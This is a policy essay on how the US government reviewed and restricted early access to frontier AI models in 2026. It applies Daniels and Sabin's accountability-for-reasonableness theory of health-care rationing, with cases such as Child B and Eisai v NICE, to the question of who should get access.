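Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved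 the model.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over which customers took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, says the administration approved customers case by case and that it was unclear what criteria they had to meet. Officials shared the decision with OpenAI only if they could reject customers, rather than just see who they were.

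CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

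Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what the changes were. He told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

| Date (2026) | Step | Who acted | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Voluntary preview scheme | President Trump | Executive order; disclaims mandatory licensing |
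| 12 June | Licence requirement for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations using Mythos 5 | Lutnick | The same export powers |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None; a request |
| 30 June | End of the controls on both Anthropic models | Commerce Department | The same export powers |
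| 9 July | Public release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after government testing | None; the White House denies giving permission |

### The case for reviewing models before release

Officials fear that attackers will use these models against the software that runs banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Carrier Management (2026). They also worry about foreign military intelligence. A delay lets US agencies look for threats and harden their own systems before hostile governments can use the model. This extends the argument for Glasswing to the government, which has its own networks to defend and knows things about foreign hackers that no company does.

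A developer also has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, because it earns money from a release while much of the damage from an attack would fall on people who aren't its customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that early review could catch weaknesses and routes to abuse sooner. But it warns that a voluntary scheme will miss developers who stay out, that 30 days might be too short, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be another target for hackers.

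A larger gap is that the framework officials completed in August applies only to closed models. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that a model must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk to be covered, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Exempting open-weight models does spare smaller developers a burden, and the US government couldn't make Chinese developers submit their models anyway. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so a review could keep a dangerous one from attackers only before then, whereas the developer of a closed model can still cut off a user later.

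Closed models would undergo a fairly strict 30-day review in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant to the released product, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

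### Why critics call it licensing

A licensing scheme forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The letter of 12 June openly imposed such a requirement, but only for foreign users of two models. Critics claim more broadly that developers of the most capable closed models now have to act as if every release needed permission. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that came after it.

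When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler came close to making the threat explicit. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order, S&P Global reported. His answer is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement, nine days before the article appeared, that releases are entirely up to the companies.

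Some evidence counts against the critics' case. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. Companies may also want a government test because it reassures customers. The critics' case would look weaker if a developer released a covered model without a preview and faced no consequences, but after June, doing so would be a large commercial risk.

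"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of access to the leading closed models, though this system lacks much of what makes an ordinary licence tolerable. Applicants for a driving licence know which test to take and which office can refuse them. A hospital left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have struggled to find anyone who accepted responsibility, because OpenAI said it had limited access at the government's request, while the White House said the decision was OpenAI's.

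Several critics accept that the government should have some power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears. They object that officials acted without published thresholds, after the launch, against a company the administration was already fighting. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. That doesn't show that the June directive was retaliation, but it left outsiders with no good way to tell whether security concerns or the dispute had motivated it.

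### The trusted-partner list

The executive order describes choosing trusted partners as a joint task, but by July the government seemed to be taking the larger role. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official again denied that the administration approved releases.

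Officials went through the completed framework with selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. It was still unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the August briefings. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

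There is no published figure for the size of the list. In June, "more than 100" organisations were cleared for one model under an export order that ended four days later, and OpenAI said only that its own group was small. These groups may have been the start of a standing list, or officials may have drawn up a separate list for each model. If the lists were separate, an organisation would have to get approval again for every release.

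Since October, the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme has been the only public way to apply for access that the government helps decide on. But the tier's rules do not promise early access to unreleased models.

RUSI suggests that trusted-partner status could bring a company commercial benefits as well as a head start on attackers. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A rural hospital probably lacks the lawyers that a large bank has to negotiate those terms.

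OpenAI, whose customers were the first to go through such a preview, complained that the preview kept the best tools from defenders and partners around the world. Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" that would give defenders certainty about access.

Secret selection also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's. It offers no evidence that anything similar has happened. But without a published list, the excluded committee might never learn that it had been at a disadvantage.

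### Access for the EU and the UK

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can request information and documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, including through independent experts. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the US order. Developers can read what the AI Office is allowed to do before they decide to sell in the EU, and can object if an official exceeds those powers.

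These two articles cover a regulator's own access to models. They don't let European officials choose which hospitals or banks get a model first, so they don't replace a fair procedure for choosing trusted partners. They also may not guarantee the regulator useful access. RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it.

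Britain's AI Security Institute has depended more on cooperation. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly. It covered models the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. This was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

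A senior US official explained the policy to Politico by saying "they're American companies" and said it had applied to every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also describes a demand that the US go first, which is milder than a permanent ban. But a delay of a few weeks can prevent the institute from testing a model before its public release, when its findings could still change the safeguards. It also leaves the US government, which helps decide who gets early access, with one less independent check on its estimate of the danger.

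## The health-care theory of fair rationing and how far it carries over

An organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away is in much the same position as an American patient of the 1990s whose health insurer refused to pay for a treatment. The insurer was usually a private company. Voters had not authorised its managers to decide who got care, and the company gained financially when it spent less. Daniels and Sabin called this "the legitimacy problem for insurers" in the subtitle of *Limits to Health Care* (1997), and they proposed accountability for reasonableness as the answer.

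In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) observed that doctors, patients and the wider public often believed that only the "bottom line" guided decisions about care, even when public agencies made them. He concluded that the legitimacy of a limit on care depends on how it is set, as well as on who has the authority to set it.

An insurer could partly justify its limits by saying that customers agreed to them when they bought the policy and could have gone elsewhere. But customers who know only what a policy excludes can't judge whether the exclusions are reasonable, and many patients had little choice because their employer picked the insurer. AI companies could make the same argument, with similar weaknesses. A hospital that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs applications either, and in 2026 the same US administration influenced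 both companies' releases.

The comparison is weaker on what the company owes the people it refuses. A patient has a contract and has paid premiums, while a hospital that has never bought anything from Anthropic needs another basis for its claim. The most plausible one is that progress in AI gives attackers better tools, which puts hospitals in danger whether or not they use AI. That seems a good reason for the industry to help hospitals defend themselves, but it doesn't show which company owes access to which hospital. A government could settle that, and the US executive order of June went part of the way by directing agencies to help rural hospitals get security tools.

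### Why Daniels and Sabin turned to procedure

Their argument starts from scarcity. However rich a country is, its health service competes with schools and housing for money, and patients compete with each other for what the service gets. Demand keeps growing as populations age and new treatments become available. Somebody therefore has to refuse some patients treatments that would help them.

Rationing health care fairly would be easier if everyone agreed on the principles. Daniels recounts that several countries set up national commissions to write them, but the results were too general and unclear to use. He traces the difficulty to three conflicts about which reasonable people keep disagreeing.

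One conflict is between getting the best results and giving everyone a fair chance. When the World Health Organization was discussing how to introduce HIV drugs, some people wanted to start with city hospitals, which would reach the most patients. Others wanted some treatment centres within reach of rural patients, even if fewer people got treatment overall. Suppose a health ministry can afford one clinic, which would treat 1,000 people in a city or 600 in a rural district. If it always chooses the larger number, the rural patients have no chance of treatment. If it holds a lottery weighted by those numbers, the rural district wins 37.5% of the time, and the expected number of people treated falls from 1,000 to 850. Some people would accept that reduction for the sake of fairness, and others would object to treating 150 fewer people on average.

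People also disagree about how much priority to give the sickest patients. Health economists measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Economists divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it produces and favour treatments with a low cost per QALY. On this measure, a QALY has the same value whether it goes to someone gravely ill or slightly ill. Most people would give the sicker patient some priority, but few would make that priority absolute, because a health service could then spend its whole budget on people it can barely help.

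The third conflict is over adding up small benefits. If curing a cold is worth a thousandth of a QALY, then curing 20,000 colds produces as many QALYs as saving someone who would live another 20 healthy years. Most people would save the life. They no longer agree when the larger group's benefit is less trivial or the smaller group's is less dramatic.

All three conflicts arise over access to AI models. The choice between a cloud provider and a hospital is partly about adding up small benefits. Hospitals with very old systems are among the worst off, but they may benefit less from the model because some of those systems can't be patched. A company that always picks the applicants with the widest reach may never give small applicants access.

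Daniels has his own theory of justice, which builds on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. He argues that health care is special because health protects people's opportunities to pursue their plans in life, and that societies should therefore provide universal access to health care. But Badano (2017) explains in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* that theories of this kind are too abstract to settle the three conflicts, because many different answers look equally just.

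People who can't agree on principles may still agree on how to make a decision. Two teams that both want to kick off first will accept a coin toss. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, which applies the theory to digital health technology, points out that people can accept the verdict of a fair trial as legitimate even when they think it is wrong.

This step in the argument depends on procedures being easier to agree on than results. They often are, but people who expect to lose under a procedure have a reason to oppose it, and people with power have a reason to choose one that suits them. In September 2026, for example, US officials insisted on a procedure that favoured them, in which they would test new models before the British institute did.

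### The four conditions

Researchers have used Daniels and Sabin's conditions to examine how hospitals set priorities in Canada and Uganda. As *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* and *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describe them, a fair and legitimate process has to meet all four:

1. The publicity condition: decision-makers must make their decisions, and the reasons for them, publicly accessible.
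2. The relevance condition: the reasons must consist of evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting the diverse needs of the people covered with limited resources. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
3. The revision and appeals condition: there must be a way to challenge decisions, and decision-makers must be able to revise them in light of the points that people raise.
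4. The enforcement condition, also called the regulative condition: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the process meets the other three.

Suppose an insurer refuses an experimental cancer treatment to a patient for whom nothing else has worked. Under the publicity condition, the insurer has to publish its reasons as well as a list of excluded treatments. It might explain that it pays only for treatments with some evidence of benefit, and that the only trial of this one found none. The patient may still think a last chance is worth taking, but can recognise that evidence of benefit is relevant, since money spent on a useless treatment can't help anyone else. The insurer couldn't justify the refusal on the grounds that the patient's employer is a minor client. If a new trial has better results, the patient's doctor can use it to reopen the case. A regulator, or a binding commitment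 by the insurer, makes sure that all of this happens.

Two people can agree that a reason is relevant and still disagree about how much it should count. In *Just health*, a reply to critics of his book of the same name, Daniels accepts that a committee may then have to vote. He stresses that members should first deliberate and look for reasons that even the losers will recognise as relevant, so that the vote is more than a count of preferences. Some critics think the relevance condition is too vague to exclude much.

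Decision-makers don't need a complete set of principles before they start. Daniels places the theory between "explicit" rationing, which sets out principles ahead of time, and "implicit" rationing, which doesn't. The theory allows a committee to develop its reasons as it faces real cases, provided the committee is open about them. He expects the public to learn from this why limits are necessary and to get better at arguing about them.

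This flexibility would suit a new field like access to AI. In April 2026 nobody could have written complete rules for a model like Mythos Preview. But Anthropic could have given its reasons each time it chose a group of partners, and later applicants could have held the company to those reasons. Its June announcement did some of this by describing how many people an attack on a typical partner could affect.

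The theory has arguably become the dominant one in health policy, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026), though Daniels has acknowledged that it is too soon to tell whether it works in practice.

### Can a fair procedure produce an unfair result?

Daniels claims that the four conditions make decisions fair as well as legitimate. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, argues that this is not clearly true, because Daniels is "remarkably unclear" about what standard of fairness the procedure satisfies.

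Her objection draws on Rawls's distinction between kinds of procedure. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else. That standard doesn't depend on the procedure, and trials sometimes fail to meet it. A fair bet has no such standard, so whatever result the dice give is fair. Rationing is like betting in that people have no agreed principle for checking the result. Yet some results, such as a rule that denied a treatment to one race, would be unjust however carefully a committee reached them. Rid concludes that "constrained pure procedural justice" describes the theory best, meaning that the procedure determines what is fair, but only within independent limits of justice. She also thinks that the four conditions need more detail and some amendment before the process itself is fair.

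Daniels replied that the practical cases discussed in his book should already have made clear the view Rid arrived at. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, likewise accept that general considerations of justice constrain decisions. For example, decisions must not be discriminatory. Daniels has since added that any outcome is only provisionally fair, because someone may find a good argument that it was unfair even though the process was sound. Until then, he thinks, it is the fairest conclusion people can reach.

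This reply answers the charge that a fair procedure could justify anything, but people still have to work out what limits justice sets on the results, and they will disagree about some of them. Nearly everyone would rule out refusing access to AI because of an applicant's race. Nationality is a harder case. The US directive of 12 June made it the test for access, even for Anthropic's own staff. Export controls often make similar distinctions, and health services also put their own residents first. But nationality is poor evidence of whether an engineer will misuse a model, especially if the engineer already works for the company that built it.

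Badano's more radical objection is that a committee can satisfy all four conditions and still impose a large loss on a few people to produce small benefits for many. Following Rawls, Badano argues that this treats society as if it were a single person. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but here the losers and the winners are different people. However, people reasonably disagree about whether such benefits can be added up, which is one reason Daniels turned to procedure. Daniels could reply that the committee should hear Badano's argument and decide.

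Badano's other criticism is harder to answer. When a committee has a long list of relevant factors and no rule for weighing them, its members have to rely on intuition. Habit or a powerful company's interests can then sway the result without anyone noticing. Publishing the reasons might not expose this, because every factor on the list looks respectable. OpenAI's criteria are open to the same problem, since a reviewer could favour a large customer and honestly cite that customer's contribution to wider security. Daniels himself has warned that a deliberative process can hide the influence of whoever really holds power.

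Other critics argue that a decision can be legitimate without meeting Daniels and Sabin's conditions. The Affordable Care Act, which extended health coverage in the United States, came out of a political process unlike the one they describe, and it still seems legitimate. This suggests that democratic elections can supply some of the legitimacy that the procedure would otherwise have to provide. AI companies have no electoral mandate, and the US commerce secretary has one only indirectly, through the president who appointed him. That mandate is a weak basis for deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5, since hardly any voter could have foreseen that decision.

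### NICE, Oregon and the American insurers

Health rationing bodies differ greatly in how closely they follow such a procedure. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, judges which treatments England's health service should fund. McPherson and Sunkin, in *The Dobson-Rawlins Pact*, describe it as accountable to the health department but operationally independent of government. It is best known for its decisions on new drugs, which bind the health service when favourable.

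NICE begins with a drug's cost per QALY. As Badano describes it, a drug whose cost per QALY is low enough needs no further justification. One with a higher cost per QALY needs support from other considerations, such as the severity of the disease or the special claims of children, and above a still higher threshold that support has to be exceptionally strong. Charlton (2019) explains in *NICE and Fair?* that NICE justifies its recommendations by appealing both to the fairness of its procedure, citing accountability for reasonableness, and to opportunity costs, meaning the health that other patients would lose if the money went to the new drug.

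In the 1990s, Oregon's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, ranked treatments in a public list and paid for those above a line that depended on its budget. Private American insurers have usually been much less open. According to a review of his book *Just Caring*, the philosopher Leonard Fleck criticised them and the rest of the US system for "invisible rationing". There were exceptions, such as the health plan Kaiser Permanente, which Daniels and Sabin listed in 2008 among the organisations explicitly applying their framework. The AI access programmes of 2026 fall between the two. They publish entry requirements, as a public health body would, but outsiders know little more about their individual refusals than about a secretive insurer's.

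### When the limit is risk instead of money

A health service refuses treatments mainly because its budget is limited. It can spend the money it saves on something else, so it can tell the patient roughly what other people stood to lose. An AI company limits access mainly because each new user adds to the danger for third parties, and nobody can identify an attack that a refusal prevented. Estimates of harm are also much less certain for AI access. Anyone can check a drug's price, but two competent experts could easily differ tenfold on the chance that a hospital will leak its access.

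Nobody has a clear mandate to decide how much total risk is acceptable, either. Daniels's theory is about sharing out the health budget fairly, and he leaves it to ordinary politics to divide public money between health and everything else. No similar process has determined how much danger from AI models the public should bear. When the White House opposed Anthropic's plan in April to extend Mythos to about 120 organisations, the two sides were partly arguing, mostly in private, about how much risk to accept. A fair procedure can help decide who gets access within a limit, but somebody with public authority needs to set that limit first.

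Health care and AI access also differ in who benefits. Health services treat patients mainly for the patients' own sake. They don't move high earners up the queue, even though getting them back to work sooner would save the economy more money. A defender's claim to an AI model depends mainly on the other people the defender protects. A closer medical parallel is giving nurses a scarce vaccine first so that they can keep treating everyone else.

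#### Applicants who lie

Patients sometimes exaggerate their symptoms to get a drug, but the harm is mostly the money wasted on it. A criminal who gets a powerful model by deception could harm thousands of people, so those who review requests for access have to be surer of an applicant before approving than reviewers in health care do.

How sure a reviewer must be that an applicant is a genuine defender depends on the ratio of harm to benefit. Let *b* be the benefit of admitting a genuine defender, *h* the harm from admitting an attacker, and *q* the probability that the applicant is genuine. Admitting the applicant does more good than harm on average if *qb* > (1 − *q*)*h*, which is the same as *q* > *h*/(*b* + *h*). If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the reviewer has to be more than 99% sure that the applicant is genuine.

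If 100 people apply and the reviewer is 95% sure that each is genuine, the rule refuses them all, although about 95 of them are genuine. This may be the right decision given what the reviewer knows, but many of the genuine applicants could probably prove their case if they knew what evidence was missing. Appeals over a medical treatment are usually about whether it would help, whereas appeals over AI access would often be about whether the company has identified the applicant correctly and understood its work.

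The same calculation shows why limited access can be useful. If customers can scan their own code but can't ask for exploits, as with Claude Security, an impostor can do less damage. The defender also benefits less, but suppose the harm falls further, to only four times the benefit. The threshold then drops to 80%, and all 100 applicants get in. These numbers are invented, and people would disagree about the real ones. But a company that refuses an application outright should at least be able to explain why more restricted access wouldn't be safe enough.

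#### People outside the scheme

A health-care body usually knows whom it serves. The relevance condition refers to the needs of a "covered population", the people who draw on a shared scheme and mostly pay for it. If the scheme is public, they can also vote for the politicians who oversee it. AI models have no such population. If a model leaked, someone could use it to attack a hospital in a country whose people never had access to it and whose government was never consulted.

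Patients of that hospital share the danger, so a company or government should owe them reasons too. They might accept that an organisation in their country can't have a model because it hasn't secured its own systems. They might even accept that the US government protects Americans first, because they expect the same loyalty from their own government. But a US official explained testing models before Britain by saying "they're American companies". Patients can learn from this only who has the power to decide, and it gives them no reason to think that the decision makes them safer.

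#### Judging organisations instead of treatments

NICE decides whether the health service should fund a drug for everyone with a certain condition, and doesn't have to judge whether a particular patient is trustworthy. Anthropic and OpenAI write general rules for each tier of access and then judge named applicants under those rules. Insurers similarly decide which treatments to cover and then whether a given patient qualifies.

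The distinction helps when time is short. A company can consult the public on its rules beforehand and revise them between releases, even if it can't hold a consultation every time a hospital applies, particularly if it aims to answer within two days. Hospitals do something similar when they agree before a pandemic on how to allocate ventilators, so that doctors don't have to debate the ethics while treating patients. Consulting beforehand would have helped less in April 2026, when Anthropic was choosing partners for a new kind of model, than it would for the next one.

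### Which conditions carry over

The revision and appeals condition applies unchanged to AI, where it probably matters more. The evidence on a cancer drug may take years to change, but the extra danger from giving someone access to an AI model can shrink within months as rival models catch up, so a refusal that made sense at first may soon stop making sense.

The enforcement condition also applies as it stands, but it will be harder to meet. The US government would be the obvious body to check whether AI companies follow a fair procedure, but it helps choose trusted partners and reviews applications for Anthropic's top tier, so it would be checking some of its own decisions. Daniels and Sabin also allow for voluntary regulation, which companies could set up without waiting for a law, but a company could abandon it when a refusal became embarrassing or a large customer complained.

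In health care, the relevance condition requires reasons to bear on meeting a covered population's health needs. For access to AI, reasons should instead bear on how much the access would protect or endanger anyone affected. Some facts that would be irrelevant in medicine would then count, such as whether the applicant is honest and how many people depend on its software. The condition would still exclude the applicant's politics and the size of its contract with the company.

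The publicity condition needs the most adapting. Daniels writes that there must be "no secrets where justice is involved", which is a fairly safe rule in medicine because publishing the criteria for a cancer drug doesn't make the cancer harder to treat. But a criminal can tailor an application to published rules, and a full explanation of a refusal might reveal how the company detects impostors. These risks justify keeping some details secret, but not the rules as a whole. A requirement that is hard to fake, such as an accreditation that takes years to earn, keeps impostors out even when it is public. If a reason is too dangerous to disclose, an independent reviewer could examine it on the applicant's behalf. The applicant would then have to trust the reviewer instead of judging the reason for themselves, which is less than Daniels and Sabin ask for.

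## Publishing rules and reasons when some details are dangerous

Suppose two hospitals with equally old computer systems apply for the same AI model, and the company admits one and refuses the other. If the company publishes its rule and its reasons, the refused hospital can point to the other decision and ask what was different about its own case. If the company publishes neither, it can treat similar applicants differently for years without even its own managers noticing.

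One purpose of Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition is to keep decisions consistent. Another is to help decision-makers learn, because most reasons rest on factual claims that other people can correct. For example, a company might refuse hospitals access because it believes they can't patch their systems quickly, while a hospital engineer might know that this is true of scanners but not of patient record systems. Publishing reasons also lets people object to them.

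A company can get these benefits without telling everyone everything. The hospital that was refused access needs to know why before it can object, but the company can tell it privately. Other applicants need the rule and some past decisions to check that the company is consistent. Full publication helps most with learning, because anyone might have a useful correction.

### What each disclosure would cost

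It is usually safe to disclose that a restriction exists, because attackers would learn about the capable model from the company's own announcement anyway. Keeping the restriction secret would mostly hurt defenders, who can't apply to a scheme they don't know about.

Impostors can learn from a published eligibility rule which documents to forge. A company can reduce that risk by publishing what applicants must show while keeping private how its reviewers check it. For example, Anthropic tells small testing firms that they may need a recent client reference, but it doesn't have to explain how it checks that the client is real.

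Reasons for individual decisions are harder to publish safely. A persistent impostor could learn something from each refusal about how the company caught them, and Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. A general reason, such as a failure to prove ownership of the systems, reveals less than the clue that first raised suspicion. Publishing reasons can also harm honest applicants. If a company announced that it had refused a named hospital because the hospital's network was insecure, attackers would know to target it. The company could instead send the full reason to the hospital and publish a version without the name.

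Publishing test evidence can be harmless or very dangerous. Anthropic published how often Mythos Preview turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits, which helps the public judge the danger without helping anyone break into Firefox. The exploits themselves, or the exact wording that got past a model's safeguards, would help attackers until someone fixed the weakness.

If the list of organisations with access were public, attackers would know whose passwords to steal. But without the list, a bank can't check whether its security supplier has the best tools, and a refused firm can't tell whether its rival got access on merit or through connections. Publishing totals by sector and country would answer some of these questions at little risk, but it wouldn't expose favouritism towards a particular firm.

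### Child B

English courts have had to decide how much a public body must explain when it refuses someone treatment. In January 1995 a ten-year-old girl, whom the courts called B, had a relapse of leukaemia. Her doctors expected her to live six to eight weeks and advised against further intensive treatment. Her father found a specialist willing to try chemotherapy for about £15,000 and, if it worked, a second bone marrow transplant for another £60,000. Each stage had roughly a 10% to 20% chance of success. The Cambridge health authority refused to pay, and the father took it to court.

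The authority's explanation changed during the dispute. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v. Cambridge Health Authority Ex parte B* (1995) quotes a February letter in which Dr Zimmern, who made the decision, told the father that the authority would not decide "on financial grounds". In his later sworn statement, Zimmern still relied heavily on medical advice, but he added that spending so much on such a small chance of success would not be an effective use of limited funds. The father had been collecting medical opinions, but he couldn't use them to rebut an argument about the needs of other patients.

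Mr Justice Laws quashed the authority's refusal. He held that when a child's life was at stake, it "must do more than toll the bell of tight resources" and had to explain its priorities. He told the authority to reconsider but did not order it to pay, according to Magrath's *Withholding of treatment for cancer upheld* (1995).

The Court of Appeal reversed his decision the same day. Sir Thomas Bingham, who gave the main judgment, said that health authorities were well known to be short of money and that a court could not decide how to divide their budgets. He thought it "totally unrealistic" to expect the authority to bring its accounts to court and show that some patient C would go without treatment if B received it.

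Bingham's point is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of who would lose, because a health authority usually can't identify that patient, just as an AI company can't name the attack that a refusal prevented. But Laws had asked for priorities, which an authority can state without identifying anyone. Zimmern could have told the father in February that he was also weighing the cost against other patients' needs. Bingham was also deciding only what a court could demand. On Daniels and Sabin's theory, the authority owes the family an explanation even if no judge will require one.

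The case also shows that a decision-maker can publish detailed reasons without names. The judgment sets out B's illness, her chances and the cost of treatment, but the court banned reports that would identify her. Bingham asked journalists to write so that B would not recognise herself, because she did not know how ill she was.

### Evidence that outsiders can't test

According to the Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, the Court of Appeal held in 2008 that fairness required NICE to give the drug company Eisai a working copy of the computer model it had used to assess Aricept, Eisai's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. NICE had relied on the model's estimates of costs and benefits when it approved the drug for only some patients, but it had given Eisai a read-only copy. Eisai therefore couldn't change an assumption and run the model again to see whether a result depended on a single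 doubtful guess. The court held that the extra time and expense for NICE did not outweigh the need for fairness.

NICE had also argued that the model was confidential because a university had built it. The judges gave that argument no weight. The High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009) recounts that the health secretary had commissioned and paid for the model for NICE to use, and that the contract did not expressly restrict its disclosure. NICE had to give a working copy to every organisation it was consulting, and PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that they had 42 days to use it. The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

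Servier's case was harder because the secret belonged to an outside researcher, John Kanis. NICE had recommended a rival to Servier's osteoporosis drug for most patients, using a model that contained Kanis's unpublished equations for predicting fractures. He had supplied them on condition that they stayed confidential. NICE couldn't just black out the equations, because a reader could have worked them out from the model's results. Even the committee that made the recommendation never saw the model. Kanis also co-wrote an editorial that criticised NICE's model and called for more transparency.

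NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, told the High Court that NICE had no power to compel disclosure and would have very little evidence about new drugs if it refused confidential data. One example he gave of such data was a drug's proposed price, which companies often don't publish until shortly before the drug goes on sale.

A secret drug price is awkward because NICE's public rule depends on the price. At the time of the case, NICE generally accepted treatments that cost up to about £20,000 per QALY and rarely accepted those above £30,000. Suppose the old treatment costs £3,000, a new drug gives patients half a QALY more, and NICE reports that the new drug costs £24,000 per QALY. If nothing else differs, anyone can work out that the new drug costs 0.5 × £24,000 = £12,000 more than the old treatment, or £15,000 in all. To keep the price secret, NICE would therefore also have to hide or blur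 the cost per QALY. Patients could still dispute the medical benefit, but they would have to trust NICE's arithmetic and couldn't check whether it had followed its own rule.

The two cases suggest, as a rough rule, that a public body has a weak claim to keep its own working methods secret from the people it is judging, but a better claim to withhold information that someone else owns and would otherwise not share.

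### What the US government withheld

The White House completed its framework for reviewing new AI models by the 1 August 2026 deadline but showed it only to selected companies. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

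Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework under the federal Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its complaint, the group asks for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the participants, and the criteria by which officials grant or withhold access. It expressly excludes the classified benchmark and the threshold at which a model becomes "covered".

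By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower set of records. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found in that set, despite the agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It withheld 30 records with 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what they are:

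- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government says that disclosing the framework could gravely damage national security, and it relied partly on an exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The document may mention details of the classified benchmark, but officials could have blacked those out, and they said they could not reasonably separate anything for release. By the standard of the Eisai case, this is the weakest of the government's claims, because the framework is its own account of how it treats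 other people. English rulings don't bind American officials, but the argument about fairness applies in any country.

The draft order is secret for a more ordinary reason. Officials need frank legal advice, including advice that a plan may be unlawful, and lawyers might not give it if they expected it to be published. But a government can keep that advice confidential and still say which law it is relying on. Protect Democracy says that officials have not named a statutory basis for the framework.

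The partners' names are more like the fracture equations in the Servier case. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that AI companies proposed some of their customers and officials then cleared them, which fits poorly with the White House's insistence in July that no permission was "required or granted". If officials chose only from these lists, a hospital that wasn't already a customer could not have gotten access.

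The government took twelve weeks to refuse Protect Democracy's request. Protect Democracy had warned that the information could be outdated within weeks, because each new model brings new decisions about access. Officials were still clearing partners in mid-September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November. A right to request records is therefore a poor substitute for routine publication when the benefit of access lasts only a few months.

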